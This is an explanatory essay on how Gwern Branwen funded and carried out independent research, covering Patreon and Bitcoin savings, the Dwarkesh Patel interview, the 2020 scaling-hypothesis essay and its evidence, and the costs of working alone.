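# Gwern's frugal independent research as a model for working outside institutions

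## Who is Gwern, and how was the work paid for?

Gwern Branwen, known to most readers as Gwern, is the pseudonym of a writer and researcher who has published on gwern.net since 2010. The site holds long essays on many subjects. On its home page, Gwern lists the best-known ones: the scaling of AI systems, neural networks that produce poetry and anime pictures, Bitcoin and the darknet markets (online black markets, mostly for drugs), blinded self-experiments, and two kinds of memory training called dual n-back and spaced repetition.

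People who work on AI are most likely to know Gwern Branwen for a 2020 essay on the scaling hypothesis, the claim that training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power is enough to produce increasingly general abilities. Gwern wrote it as an independent researcher, someone who works without direction from an employer or university and lives on savings, donations, grants or side work. In November 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a long interview in which Gwern described living this way and where the money came from. Gwern keeps an annotated transcript, *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, on gwern.net. The figures in it are Gwern's own, and there are no accounts or tax records to check them against.

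### From Wikipedia to gwern.net

Gwern started editing the English Wikipedia in January 2004. Gwern's *Wikipedia Résumé*, which covers the years up to 2017, reports more than 95,000 edits. Many only undid vandalism, and Gwern gives them little credit. Gwern is proud of articles on subjects such as the Medici Bank, the Brethren of Purity (a secretive circle of medieval Muslim philosophers) and the Japanese poet Fujiwara no Teika.

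Gwern could spend eight hours a day editing Wikipedia when absorbed in a subject, or twenty minutes when not, and told Patel that the work taught more than any school or college course did. Gwern would become obsessed with a topic, read everything available on it, and find that Wikipedia had no good article. Gwern started by adding a fact here and there, then compiled and summarised material, and then wrote whole articles. By the end, Gwern had learned to finish things. The work was almost entirely unpaid. Gwern earned money from only one Wikipedia article, on Teika, by selling it to the New World Encyclopedia, a project with ties to the Unification Church.

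Gwern left Wikipedia partly because its editors were growing less welcoming. They objected to epigraphs and long quotations, and anyone could delete an article years after its author had finished it. Gwern dates the change to the Seigenthaler affair of 2005, when a hoax biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler stayed up for months and embarrassed Wikipedia. Gwern gave another reason to the blogger Adam Mastroianni at a writing residency in Berkeley (*2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*). Wikipedia's editors may only summarise what others have published, and Gwern increasingly wanted to do original analysis, run self-experiments and host copies of papers.

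A personal site allowed all of that. It also suited Gwern's habit of posting a draft at once and revising it, sometimes for a decade. Branwen's *About This Website* describes the intended reader as Gwern's future self, who is intelligent and interested but forgetful. By November 2022 the site held more than 4.38 million words, including documents by other people that Gwern had transcribed. It drew about 8 million page views in its first decade.

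For years the site cost very little to run. Hosting came to $118 for all of 2011 and mostly stayed under $10 a month from mid-2012 through 2016. The bills rose gradually in 2017 and 2018 as Gwern put more full papers and scanned books online, then jumped in 2019, when archived websites, images and videos pushed the most expensive month to about $124. In 2020 Gwern moved the site to a dedicated server with cheaper bandwidth, which also held some large machine-learning datasets and cost around $50 a month. A later server with more space cost about $60. Gwern needed money mainly to support the time spent on the work, and estimates that reading alone took eight to ten hours a day between 2010 and 2020.

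### The interview and the pseudonym

Patel and Gwern had met at a private conference. Gwern agreed to an interview on the condition that Patel publish only text, with no recording of Gwern's voice or face. They talked in person for several hours in August 2024, while Gwern was visiting the Bay Area. Afterwards they edited the transcript together, cutting padding, moving some questions and adding links. Gwern therefore had a chance to reread the answers about money before publication, which makes them somewhat better evidence than remarks in a live broadcast.

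Patel wanted a video anyway, since hardly anyone who watches a podcast will read its transcript. Voice actors, computer graphics and synthetic speech were all disappointing. Patel eventually re-enacted the conversation with a friend, Chris Painter, who spoke Gwern's lines, and then replaced Painter with an animated avatar. Patel writes on the episode page, *Gwern*, that this was done to protect Gwern's anonymity, and that Gwern found the idea amusing enough to agree. Gwern remembers finding it hilarious but doubting that it was wise. Some viewers complained that the "AI voice" sounded robotic, though it was Painter's own voice, and Painter made a T-shirt stating that he was not Gwern.

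The interviewer first asked about the most underrated benefit of anonymity, and Gwern's main answer was that it helps a writer get a hearing. Readers who know who a writer is can assign the writer to a type and read no further. With a pseudonym, they "have to at least read you a little bit" before dismissing anything. Gwern also mentioned safety, but ranked it lower. Strangers who don't know an address can't mail heroin to it or send armed police there with a false report. The threat was real, since someone had tried to extort Gwern in 2013.

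A pseudonym matters more for someone outside institutions than for a professor. Readers who look up an unaffiliated author and find no academic post and no degree in the subject have an excuse to stop reading, and a pseudonym hides this background along with other biographical details. In *About Gwern*, Branwen makes the related complaint that the biographical facts people most want about an author are the ones that teach them least.

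The argument works best for an unknown name. By 2024, Gwern's pseudonym had twenty years of edits and essays attached to it, and a lasting pseudonym gains a reputation much as a legal name does. Near the end of the same interview, Gwern describes readers who treat the site as gospel and others who see its author as a covert extremist plotting against Western society. Both groups are projecting onto the author, so whatever protection the pseudonym gave against that seems to have weakened as Gwern became famous.

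### The income of 2024 and the "$12K" figure

Gwern told Patel that "Patreon and savings" supported the full-time writing. Patreon, a website where readers pay a writer or artist a regular sum, brought in $900 to $1,000 a month. Savings covered the rest. They came from Bitcoin that Gwern had held since its early days, which Gwern called luck, and they were enough to support the writing for a long time, "but not forever".

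Gwern also spent as little as possible. Gwern lived "in the middle of nowhere", rarely travelled or ate out, cooked at home, used a free gym and had no health insurance. When damp rotted the bedroom floor and it began to collapse, it was repaired with scrap wood and a joist. Gwern likened this life to a graduate student's, but with better ramen, and didn't much mind it because the days were spent reading anyway.

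Patel's title for the episode describes an "Anonymous writer who predicted AI trajectory on $12K/year salary". "Salary" is the wrong word, since nobody employed Gwern. The figure is also less reliable than it looks. Patel inferred during the conversation that Gwern lived on less than $12,000 a year because Patreon paid up to $1,000 a month, but Gwern had just said that savings covered part of the expenses.

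Gwern's spending in a year equals that year's Patreon income plus whatever Gwern drew from savings. The Patreon income was between $10,800 and $12,000, before any fees and taxes. The amount drawn from savings is unknown, but there must have been some, because Gwern mentioned a "rest" to cover. Gwern also talked about runway, which is how long savings will last at the current gap between spending and income, and this too suggests that spending exceeded income. So $12,000 is closer to the minimum Gwern spent in a year than to the maximum Patel took it for.

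It isn't established how far the true figure was above the floor. Gwern neither confirmed nor corrected the $12,000. Asked what life was like on that sum, Gwern described it, and when Patel repeated the number, Gwern talked about having been lucky so far with emergencies. The annotated copy has Gwern's bracketed notes throughout, but none of them addresses this exchange. That may mean the number was not wildly wrong, though it is thin evidence. Gwern gave no figure for rent or savings. At least one podcast directory lists Patel's episode, with a release date of 13 November 2024, under a title that doesn't mention money, *Gwern Branwen - How an Anonymous Researcher Predicted AI's Trajectory*.

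A few purchases Gwern has documented also seem inconsistent with a flat $12,000 a year. In December 2017 Gwern bought parts for a machine-learning workstation with two graphics cards for about $3,800, nearly a third of Patel's annual figure. A standing desk in 2020 cost $609, and the later server cost about $720 a year. These expenses fell in different years, and savings could easily have covered them, but Gwern was plainly less frugal about tools than about comforts.

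Gwern could probably have earned more, but did almost nothing to advertise the Patreon page, being "too proud to shill it harder". The usual rewards for paying readers didn't appeal either, since Gwern dislikes writing regular newsletters and didn't want a paywall. The writing on the site is in the public domain, so anyone may copy it for free.

### Earlier work for institutions

Before Patreon and Bitcoin provided most of the money, Gwern took commissions. The version of *About Gwern* current in 2024 describes Gwern as a freelance writer and researcher and lists a dozen organisations and people that Gwern had "worked for, published in, or consulted for". Two of them are close to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. They are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (2012 and 2013), which was still called the Singularity Institute when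 the work began, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) (2012), which teaches reasoning skills. The list also includes the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017), *Wired* magazine (2015), the FBI (2016), companies such as the wallet maker Bellroy and the web company Mobify, and private clients from 2009 onward.

Gwern doesn't say which of these paid, or how much, or what most of the work was. In the comments on the 2013 LessWrong post *Recent updates to gwern.net 2012–2013*, a reader marvelled at how much Gwern had written. Gwern replied that at least two of the pieces were for the Singularity Institute (MIRI's former name) and so counted as a job, since "one has to eat, after all". Gwern also invited anyone else with work to offer to get in touch.

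Some of the research on gwern.net existed because an institution wanted it, including the site's first big success, a 2011 guide to the drug market Silk Road that brought in hundreds of thousands of visits. Gwern told Patel that the page came from curiosity, from reading a news article and seeing that people wanted the details it left out. According to *About This Website*, the page was also commissioned, after Gwern complained about the shallow press coverage.

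Gwern still counts as an independent researcher, because side work is a common way to pay for independence. But Gwern did not live on reader donations from the start. The paid work seems to have tapered off. The last named client dates from 2017, and by 2024 Gwern was turning down new commissions.

### How far the life was chosen

Gwern wanted much of this life. Asked what to maximise in life, Gwern answered "rabbit holes", meaning new subjects to explore exhaustively. Looking back on the decade of all-day reading, Gwern recalled "having little else I needed or wanted to do". Gwern also foresaw some of the lost earnings. Gwern spent years on volunteer programming, mostly small fixes to other people's software, and wrote that such work "will never impress an interviewer or earn a fellowship", but still thought the time well spent.

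Gwern lost the option of ordinary employment in stages, and only the first looks like a decision. Gwern dropped out of computer science at university because the Java courses were "excruciatingly boring and painful". Without that, Gwern thinks, a career as an AI researcher or a manager at a big AI company was quite plausible, and would have been satisfying apart from the regret of not being free to write. The early essays on darknet markets and behavioural genetics then put employers off. The Silk Road guide was a paid commission that made the site well known, but it was also the kind of writing that deterred employers. The only remaining way in that Gwern could see was to found a startup, for which Gwern felt temperamentally unsuited.

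Gwern seems to have wanted the frugality much less than the work. When Patel asked what it would take to move to San Francisco, Gwern said the obstacle was "mostly just money". Each month there would use up many months of runway, and Gwern, a self-described miser, hated the thought. Gwern would have accepted an offer of $50,000 to $100,000 a year to live in the city and keep writing full time "in a heartbeat".

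That hypothetical offer changes only the place and the money, not the work. Taken at face value, it means that Gwern chose the reading and writing, and put up with the cheap house and lack of insurance because they allowed more years of it. But it's hard to separate fully what Gwern chose from what Gwern put up with. Gwern also claimed to be satisfied with living like a monk, and someone who minded poverty more would presumably have advertised the Patreon page.

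After the interview, donations from listeners helped Gwern move to the Bay Area sooner. In a note added to the Inkhaven interview, Gwern reported spending substantially fewer hours reading by late 2025. Programming, travel, a personal life and meeting people now took up much of the day, and Gwern was still working out how to fit writing around them.

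## Did working alone help Gwern see where AI was going?

Gwern became known among AI researchers for *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written at the end of that decade of all-day reading. It responded to GPT-3, a language model that the company OpenAI had described in a paper in May 2020. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training, which was 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had changed little else. Gwern thought the design was obsolete and the training was done "in the dumbest way possible", and so found the results even more striking.

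### The argument of the essay

Gwern begins with few-shot learning, the ability to do a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, without further training. GPT-3 could often do this with tasks such as unscrambling anagrams or solving analogies from a college entrance exam, while GPT-2 mostly could not. The ability appeared when the network got bigger, without anyone having designed it.

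Gwern then collects similar cases under the name "blessings of scale". Problems that seem to need a cleverer algorithm often go away once the network, the data and the compute are large enough. For example, an AI agent that trains on a few hundred levels of a video game learns those levels and gets worse at others. If it trains on thousands of levels, it starts to handle new ones.

Gwern's explanation is that a large network behaves like a huge collection of smaller models, some of which memorise while others find general methods. Memorising works at first, because a table of tens of thousands of sums may take up no more room in a network than a general procedure for addition. But text from the whole internet contains far more sums than any table can hold, so with enough data the general procedure makes better predictions and the network comes to rely on it.

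Gwern's explanation of why predicting text should produce anything like intelligence starts with how much information a model needs to specify each character. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings that down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense. People manage about 0.7. The later gains are tiny but hard to get. Always choosing the right pronoun for someone called Janelle, for example, saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern argues that closing the remaining gap between a good model and a person requires reasoning, such as knowing that ice cream in a freezer won't melt, or that someone who died ten sentences ago is still dead. The figures are only illustrative, and Gwern based them on watching small networks train.

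Gwern draws the "strong" scaling hypothesis from all this. On this view, once researchers have an architecture that can grow, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks. Gwern attributes a weaker version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which compute is necessary but researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind.

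Gwern had never found the argument from text prediction convincing by itself. Many algorithms are intelligent in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Learning to reason might take more text than exists, or the architecture might stop improving. Gwern also expected disappointment because improvement seemed to be slowing after a run of large models from other companies, and thought further scaling would be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters.

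GPT-3 was well past that size, and the gains from scaling hadn't slowed. Gwern later called it "the crucial test", because the GPT-3 paper should have been dull if scaling were bogus and much more impressive than GPT-2's if scaling worked. A chart of few-shot learning in the first pages convinced Gwern that scaling worked.

The test could have gone the other way, which makes Gwern's change of mind more credible but also means that Gwern did not predict GPT-3. In the essay, Gwern gives up a doubt very quickly and then draws the consequences in public. Gwern also kept adding to the essay, and some passages date from October and December 2020, when outsiders had been trying the model for months.

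### The evidence from the laboratories

By 2020 several groups had measured how performance improves with scale. At the Chinese company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on slices of data, each about twice the size of the last. In all four tasks the error followed a power law, meaning it fell by the same percentage with every doubling of the data.

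The error is proportional to m^β, where m is the number of training examples. Theorists had expected β to be −0.5 or −1, but Hestness and colleagues mostly found values between −0.07 and −0.35. For models that predict words it was about −0.066, so doubling the data cut the error by only 4.5%, and halving the error would take about 39,000 times as much data. The most important finding for Gwern's purposes was that two quite different designs gave almost the same exponent. A better architecture lowered the error at every data size, but doubling the data still cut it by about the same percentage.

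Gwern told Patel that the paper by Hestness and colleagues should have been the most important of its year, because it showed scaling laws continuing practically forever. Hestness and colleagues were more cautious. Their largest models drifted off the trend, though they thought better tuning would help, and they expected the error to stop falling eventually.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of them at OpenAI, extended the work to the kind of network that GPT-3 uses. They measured the loss, a number that is lower when a model predicts text better. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, they found

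L(N) ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5% (a factor of 2^−0.076). Similar laws held for data and compute, in some cases over a more than ten-million-fold range, while the shape of the network hardly affected the loss.

Kaplan and colleagues left two things open. They did not know whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks. They also noticed that their laws for data and compute contradict each other if extended far enough, so that at least one has to fail. Their rough estimate put the breaking point at a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute. (A petaflop/s-day is what a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second gets through in a day.)

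The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), answered the question about useful tasks. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, comparing them mainly shows the effect of size. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with size, and it rose faster when the models had a few examples to work from than with none.

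Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, already a third of the way to the estimated breaking point. When Gwern wrote that models with trillions of parameters would be both possible and useful, he was making a forecast about a range where the best available scaling laws were expected to stop working.

One calculation in the essay also appears to be wrong. Gwern gives GPT-2's loss as 3.3 and GPT-3's as 1.73, and concludes that the loss had halved. But the 3.3 is in bits, while the 1.73 comes from a formula that seems to use nats, the unit in Kaplan and colleagues' work. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so GPT-2's loss is 2.3 nats and the drop is about a quarter. The correction helps Gwern's case, because Gwern projected a further drop of nearly 30% for a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute. That would be at least as big as the drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which had just caused such surprise.

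### How the hypothesis has fared

The scaling hypothesis has held up better than Gwern's guesses about companies. In 2020 Gwern doubted that many organisations would change course, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". In May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* named Facebook, DeepMind and Google Brain among those building very large models, and reported that the curves still had not bent. It also predicted that big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out that November, and Gwern has since labelled the forecast "the most important wrong prediction".

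Gwern also had to stop treating the number of parameters as the measure of progress, and the version of the scaling hypothesis that survived is about compute. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study indicated that the largest models had been trained on too little data for their size, and Gwern then expected parameter counts to level off.

Late in 2024, headlines announced that scaling was dead. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, reported that many people saw GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a disappointment that supported this view, but judged that the race to scale up was not over. Companies have certainly kept buying compute. According to *Our latest work*, a November 2026 listing from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433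 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was tripling each year.

Spending is evidence of what companies believe, and some of it presumably pays for serving customers. It's hard to say whether scale alone is enough, because the laboratories changed their methods as they grew. After training a model to predict text, they now use heavy reinforcement learning, which trains the model further by rewarding good results. Gwern replies, in a note added to the Patel transcript, that reinforcement learning still depends on a powerful model trained on text.

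### How Gwern came to believe it

Gwern came across the idea in the mid-2000s in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both argued that AI would make little progress until computers approached the power of the brain, and that researchers would then find the right algorithms. Gwern, sure that algorithms required deep mathematical insight, thought this was "magical thinking". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, updated the same extrapolations on a blog. As Gwern remembers them, Legg's dates were about 2019 for the first generalist system, 2025 for roughly human-like agents and 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Gwern read the posts closely but remained sceptical.

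Gwern's view of AI changed over most of the 2010s. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest, and Gwern wondered whether it was an isolated success or the start of what Moravec had described. In later papers, researchers used bigger datasets and went from one graphics processor (GPU) to two and then eight. Gwern noted each paper and moved on. By Gwern's account there was no single moment of insight, and the expected date of AGI, once well after 2050, moved closer by about two years every year. It didn't move steadily. Gwern decided that the excitement over AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had gone too far, but the GPT models then changed Gwern's view again.

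These recollections date from 2024 and 2025, and people tend to remember such things as neater than they were. The 2020 essay itself is better evidence. In it, Gwern admits about the advocates of scaling: "I was wrong and they were right".

Gwern's way of working suited a slow change of mind. Gwern pursued two or three obsessions at a time and switched when tired of one. Many essays grew gradually. One, about why crude forms of learning persist beneath smarter ones, began with the question of why companies don't evolve, and over the years Gwern added research on neural networks and then a theory of pain. Gwern wrote other essays in one sitting after years of taking unconnected notes, and the scaling essay was closer to these. In the Inkhaven interview, Gwern said that the pieces had been accumulating since about 2011 and only "snapped" into place with GPT-3.

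Gwern compares the daily reading and tidying to gardening, and the writing to a harvest that many people with good ideas avoid because it is tedious. By 2024, Gwern typically began the day by correcting the previous day's work on the site, then read for hours, sometimes writing in response to a comment or question. Towards evening, already tired, Gwern turned to larger projects and then went to the gym.

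Gwern usually wrote ideas up because of an argument, and claims to get more use out of arguing with strangers online than nearly any other writer. After reading the GPT-3 paper, Gwern found people on Twitter saying it proved how badly scaling worked, and was angry enough to write everything up. Gwern mostly writes for personal satisfaction, including perfume reviews and poems, but wanted the scaling essay to alert people in AI safety and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

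### What independence contributed

Time and the freedom to choose topics are the best reasons to think that independence helped. Gwern could follow image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models for nine years without publishing anything that tied them together, because nobody was waiting for a result. That would have been difficult for a university researcher. When asked what life would have been like without the internet, Gwern imagined an academic career on narrower subjects that could yield regular publications. Gwern also had no favourite method to defend, unlike the many researchers who had built careers on ingenious algorithms.

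Seeing the field from outside may also have helped. Gwern argues that papers give a misleading account of where ideas come from. Researchers try many things on many GPUs, one works, and they write it up as a product of insight. Each assumes that their own success was a lucky accident and that the lab next door really does work by deep thought. Someone who reads hundreds of papers can notice that the ideas always come with many GPUs. Salaried researchers could notice this too, though, if they read as much.

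Most of the people Gwern credits with being right early worked inside institutions. Legg was at DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei (a coauthor of the Kaplan paper) were at OpenAI. They believed in scaling before Gwern did. Gwern also told Patel that wide learning wasn't necessary, because Legg and Amodei were broadly curious but not extreme polymaths, and that the links Gwern now draws to primate brains came after the belief in scaling. Gwern qualified this a little in a later note, saying that old journals on symbolic AI, which tried to program intelligence as explicit rules, had been useful for learning what an AI bubble looks like and how limited the earlier systems were.

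All the decisive evidence came from organisations with compute. Hestness and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time, which would have taken Gwern's two-GPU home workstation about 25 years. Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost around $5 million, some 400 times Patel's figure for a year of Gwern's living expenses. At a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), one participant compared such projects to particle accelerators, which need many people with different skills. Several other participants expected the trends to continue, so once GPT-3 existed, Gwern was not alone in reading it that way.

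Independence therefore seems to have given Gwern an edge over academics, who by Gwern's account had almost no interest in large models, but not over the people building them. It better explains how Gwern could publish the essay than how Gwern came to believe in scaling. Kaplan and colleagues had already written that larger models would probably keep improving. Gwern's essay added that this was the way to reach AGI, that most experts had been badly wrong, and that DeepMind lacked the conviction to act. An AI company's employee would have had trouble publishing all that. Gwern had no employer to embarrass, and earlier essays had already put off most potential employers. A single case can't establish much more, because the researchers who were wrong don't get interviewed about it. Other independent researchers presumably also read all day in the 2010s and missed scaling entirely.

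### The pipeline

Gwern has a separate explanation for writing so much, adapted from a model that the physicist William Shockley published in 1957. It doesn't depend on independence or unusual intelligence. To publish a scientific paper, a researcher must have an idea, run an experiment, analyze the results, write them up, submit the paper and get it through the journal's review. Failure at any stage means no published paper. If a researcher completes each of n stages with probability p, the chance of finishing a project is pⁿ, so small differences in p compound across the stages.

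In Gwern's example, one scientist finishes each stage with probability 0.5 and ends up with one paper, while another, at 0.6, ends up with ten. The principle is right, but the numbers don't fit six stages. Over n stages, the second scientist would produce (0.6/0.5)ⁿ, or 1.2ⁿ, times as many papers as the first, which is only about three times as many when n is six.

| Stages | Projects finished at 0.5 | Projects finished at 0.6 | Ratio |
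|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 13.0% | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 4.7% | 3.0 |
| 13 | 0.012% | 0.13% | 10.7 |

With six stages, the steadier scientist publishes about three times as much. A tenfold gap takes about 13 stages, and then even the steadier scientist has to start more than 7,000 projects to publish ten. The probability would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.73 to produce a tenfold gap in six stages, which is no longer a small advantage. The model also assumes that both scientists start the same number of projects and that success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at the next.

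The same arithmetic suggests how independence could have mattered. Gwern posts drafts straight to the site, which removes two stages, submission and journal review. If a project has a 0.5 chance of passing each stage, going from six stages to four quadruples the number of finished projects, a bigger gain than raising the chance to 0.6 at all six. But the two lost stages are also where somebody might catch a mistake. Most people who work alone still don't finish. Gwern recalls five or six who announced blinded experiments on themselves with small doses of LSD, hoping to prove Gwern wrong, and never reported a result.

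### Choosing work when AI may soon do much of it

By August 2024, belief in scaling was affecting what Gwern chose to work on. Gwern thought it reasonable to plan for AGI in 2028, a date associated with Anthropic. On that assumption, many projects would be useful for two or three years before an AI could do them equally well. Gwern tried to take on only work that met at least one of three conditions: Gwern would enjoy it whatever AI could do, it was just the human part of a larger job, or it recorded something not yet written down.

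Enjoyment is reason enough to do a piece of work. Doing the human part means stating clearly what one wants and why, and leaving the execution to a later AI. Gwern sees little risk in this, because if AGI is late the author can still do the work. Waiting is riskier when the value of the work depends on timing, and Gwern makes an exception when there is a compelling reason to act now. The scaling essay would surely have qualified, since a warning is of little use once everyone can see what it warned about.

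The unwritten material consists of preferences, judgements and memories, which no AI could reliably reconstruct from other sources. As Gwern puts it, "the AI cannot eat ice cream for you". Gwern also thinks that writing them down gives people some influence over future models, which learn from text and cannot learn about values that nobody has expressed.

Gwern's two most recently published poems as of November 2025 show the rule in practice. Gwern got the idea for one on a flight out of San Francisco, when the plane climbed in a wide spiral and Gwern was struck that nobody on board was afraid. A language model suggested borrowing the form of William Carlos Williams's "The Red Wheelbarrow". Gwern kept asking for more suggestions and choosing among them until the poem was right.

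## What did this way of working cost, and can others copy it?

One of Gwern's essays quotes the novelist David Foster Wallace on Michael Joyce, a professional tennis player who had played every day since childhood and had almost no life outside the sport. Patel brought up the essay and asked what Gwern had given up in the same way. "I've amputated my life in many respects professionally and personally," Gwern replied, naming travel first. Gwern envied people who could travel and socialise, and envied insiders at companies such as Anthropic for their power. Gwern had passed up any career, along with more fanciful lives as a trader or a Buddhist monk, to read papers every day and hope that something good came of it.

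Patel doubted that the trade-off was necessary. The economist Tyler Cowen travels constantly and still writes a great deal, and Jack Clark writes while holding an influential job at Anthropic. Gwern attributed the difference from Cowen mostly to stamina. Cowen can read books on a plane, write in an airport and record podcasts after eight hours of conversation, which would leave Gwern collapsed in a hotel room. An independent writer with more stamina might therefore not have to give up travel. A conventional career would be harder to keep, because Gwern follows odd subjects for years in case some detail turns out to matter, and few employers would pay for that.

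Some of the effort was also wasted. As a young fan of the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, Gwern read everything ever written about it in English to work out why it turned out as it did, and burned out without a solid answer. Hardly any of that reading was useful for later essays. Readers also complain about the time Gwern spends on the design of gwern.net. Gwern admits that this work can't be justified by its benefit to society and does it for pleasure, though checking the formatting of old pages means rereading them and sometimes finding things to fix. Gwern advises other writers to leave web design alone until they have at least 100,000 words to put on a site. A manager would probably have stopped both projects, but might also have stopped Gwern's nine years of unfocused reading about neural networks.

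### Working without colleagues

When Patel asked about the pitfalls of working in isolation, Gwern first warned that someone who writes alone can be "arbitrarily wrong" and turn into a crank with one big theory. As a small example, a colleague might have caught the scaling essay's apparent confusion of bits with nats.

Gwern partly makes up for the lack of colleagues by posting pieces on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and fixing the problems commenters find. Blinded experiments also help. In Van Nostrand and Branwen's *Self-experiment risk-taking interview* (2026), Gwern describes feeling sure that a substance was working, then finding out that it had been a placebo day. A year of Gwern's records also seemed to show a strong benefit from low-level laser therapy, a light treatment. Gwern couldn't blind that test, so a coin toss decided whether to use the laser, and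 the effect fell to zero. Gwern had made these mistakes despite already knowing about placebo effects.

Experiments like these can test questions such as whether a supplement affects sleep, but nobody can run a blinded trial of an essay about the future of AI. On subjects like that, where a big mistaken theory would do the most damage, a solitary writer depends on critics and has to be willing to listen to them.

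The other pitfall is emotional. A writer with no colleagues to persuade ends up shouting at an internet "that continues to be wrong despite your shouting". Gwern has often seen independent writers become resentful and disappointed, then bitter, and descend into "crankdom", and thinks this ends their work. They could have continued by dropping the argument and finding another subject.

Gwern's remedy is to use spite as motivation to sit down and do the tedious work, as happened when Twitter's reaction to GPT-3 provoked the scaling essay. Once the piece is written, the writer has to let the anger go, because holding on to it is "poisoning yourself". Gwern keeps two or three obsessions going, which probably makes this easier because there is always something else to turn to.

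The advice seems sensible, but Gwern's version includes letting go of the ideas as well as the anger, and some ideas need advocates who persist, even though it can be hard for those advocates to tell whether they are early or cranks. Moravec and Kurzweil kept making their case about computing power for years while readers like Gwern dismissed it as magical thinking.

### The argument over "more Gwerns"

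Patel brought up the Patreon page because Gwern never did. Patel argued that if this kind of work had adequate funding, Gwern could keep going, and more people who wanted to be independent researchers would see that it was viable and do it themselves.

Gwern didn't share the goal. "I just want more writers and more activeness and more agency in general," Gwern said, and would be perfectly happy if someone only wrote better Reddit comments without being paid. Gwern happens to like writing long essays, but someone else might write Twitter threads, or write nothing and host copies of papers so that links to them keep working.

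Gwern also denied that others could copy this life. It had taken luck with Bitcoin, good health and a temperament content with very little, and it "can't last forever, and so it won't". Gwern said would-be writers should understand that "this is not an example they can imitate", and suggested they might try a paid newsletter, or a programming job with writing on the side. At Inkhaven, the Berkeley writing residency, Gwern again disclaimed being a role model, this time for the habit of working on whichever idea is most annoying.

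Gwern's position fit the facts better as of August 2024. After fourteen years of gwern.net, readers were paying about $1,000 a month, which didn't cover even a very cheap life. Anyone who copied the visible parts, the Patreon page and the frugality, would have lacked the Bitcoin. But Patel was talking about what might happen if the funding were adequate, and Gwern never quite answered that. Funding can replace a lucky investment, though people would still need the temperament for this kind of work.

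There is also a selection effect. Patel interviewed Gwern because the work had succeeded, and people who tried the same thing and failed don't get invited onto podcasts. Suppose 1,000 people live cheaply and read all day, and ten of them become known for it. Now suppose only 20 people try, and ten succeed. The interviews with those ten might sound identical in both cases, but copying these people would be reckless in the first case and sensible in the second.

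Interviews with successful people can't show which habits mattered, either, because the 990 who failed may have been just as frugal and read just as much. Bitcoin is the clearest example, since someone with the same habits who had put the same money into a worse investment might have had to stop writing years earlier. Gwern's remark about embittered writers is rare evidence about the people who stopped, but it covers only those visible enough for Gwern to notice.

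### Why one month in San Francisco costs so much

Gwern's reluctance to move to San Francisco came down to runway, which is a simple sum:

runway = savings ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

The figures below are invented, since Gwern has never published the real ones. They are based on an assumed $100,000 in savings and $950 a month from readers, and exclude taxes, interest and inflation.

| Monthly spending | Drawn from savings each month | Runway | Runway after a $20,000 emergency |
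|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $550 | 182 months (about 15 years) | 145 months (about 12 years) |
| $6,000 | $5,050 | 20 months | 16 months |

Living in the city costs four times as much as the cheap life, but it uses up savings about nine times as fast, because the $950 covers most of the cheap life's expenses and very little of the city's. The savings spent in one month there would pay for about nine months of writing elsewhere.

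The last column shows why Gwern kept mentioning health and the absence of emergencies. A $20,000 bill takes three years of work from the frugal writer and four months from the city dweller. The frugal writer still has far more time left, but a lot can go wrong in fifteen years of planned writing, and Gwern had no health insurance.

If a donor gave the city dweller in the example $50,000 a year, the minimum Gwern had said would be enough for him to move, that person would draw only about $880 a month from savings. The savings would then last more than nine years. With a little over $60,000 a year, the city dweller would not need to draw on them at all.

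### After the appeal

Patel thought this sounded "very doable", and the episode ended with an appeal for money. Gwern reports in background notes to the transcript that the appeal did far better than expected. Donations eventually reached six figures, and some people offered Gwern a temporary place to live. In May 2025, Gwern began spending much more time in the Bay Area.

Six figures means at least $100,000, and only about two years have passed since the episode came out, so the donations have averaged at least $4,000 a month, roughly four times the Patreon income of 2024. That minimum is close to the bottom of the range Gwern had named, but the actual average could be much higher. Gwern hasn't said how much of the money will recur.

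This is good evidence for part of Patel's case, that readers were willing to pay and that pride had been costing Gwern a lot of money. It is weaker evidence that an unknown writer could do the same, because Gwern was already well known and could make the request on a popular podcast.

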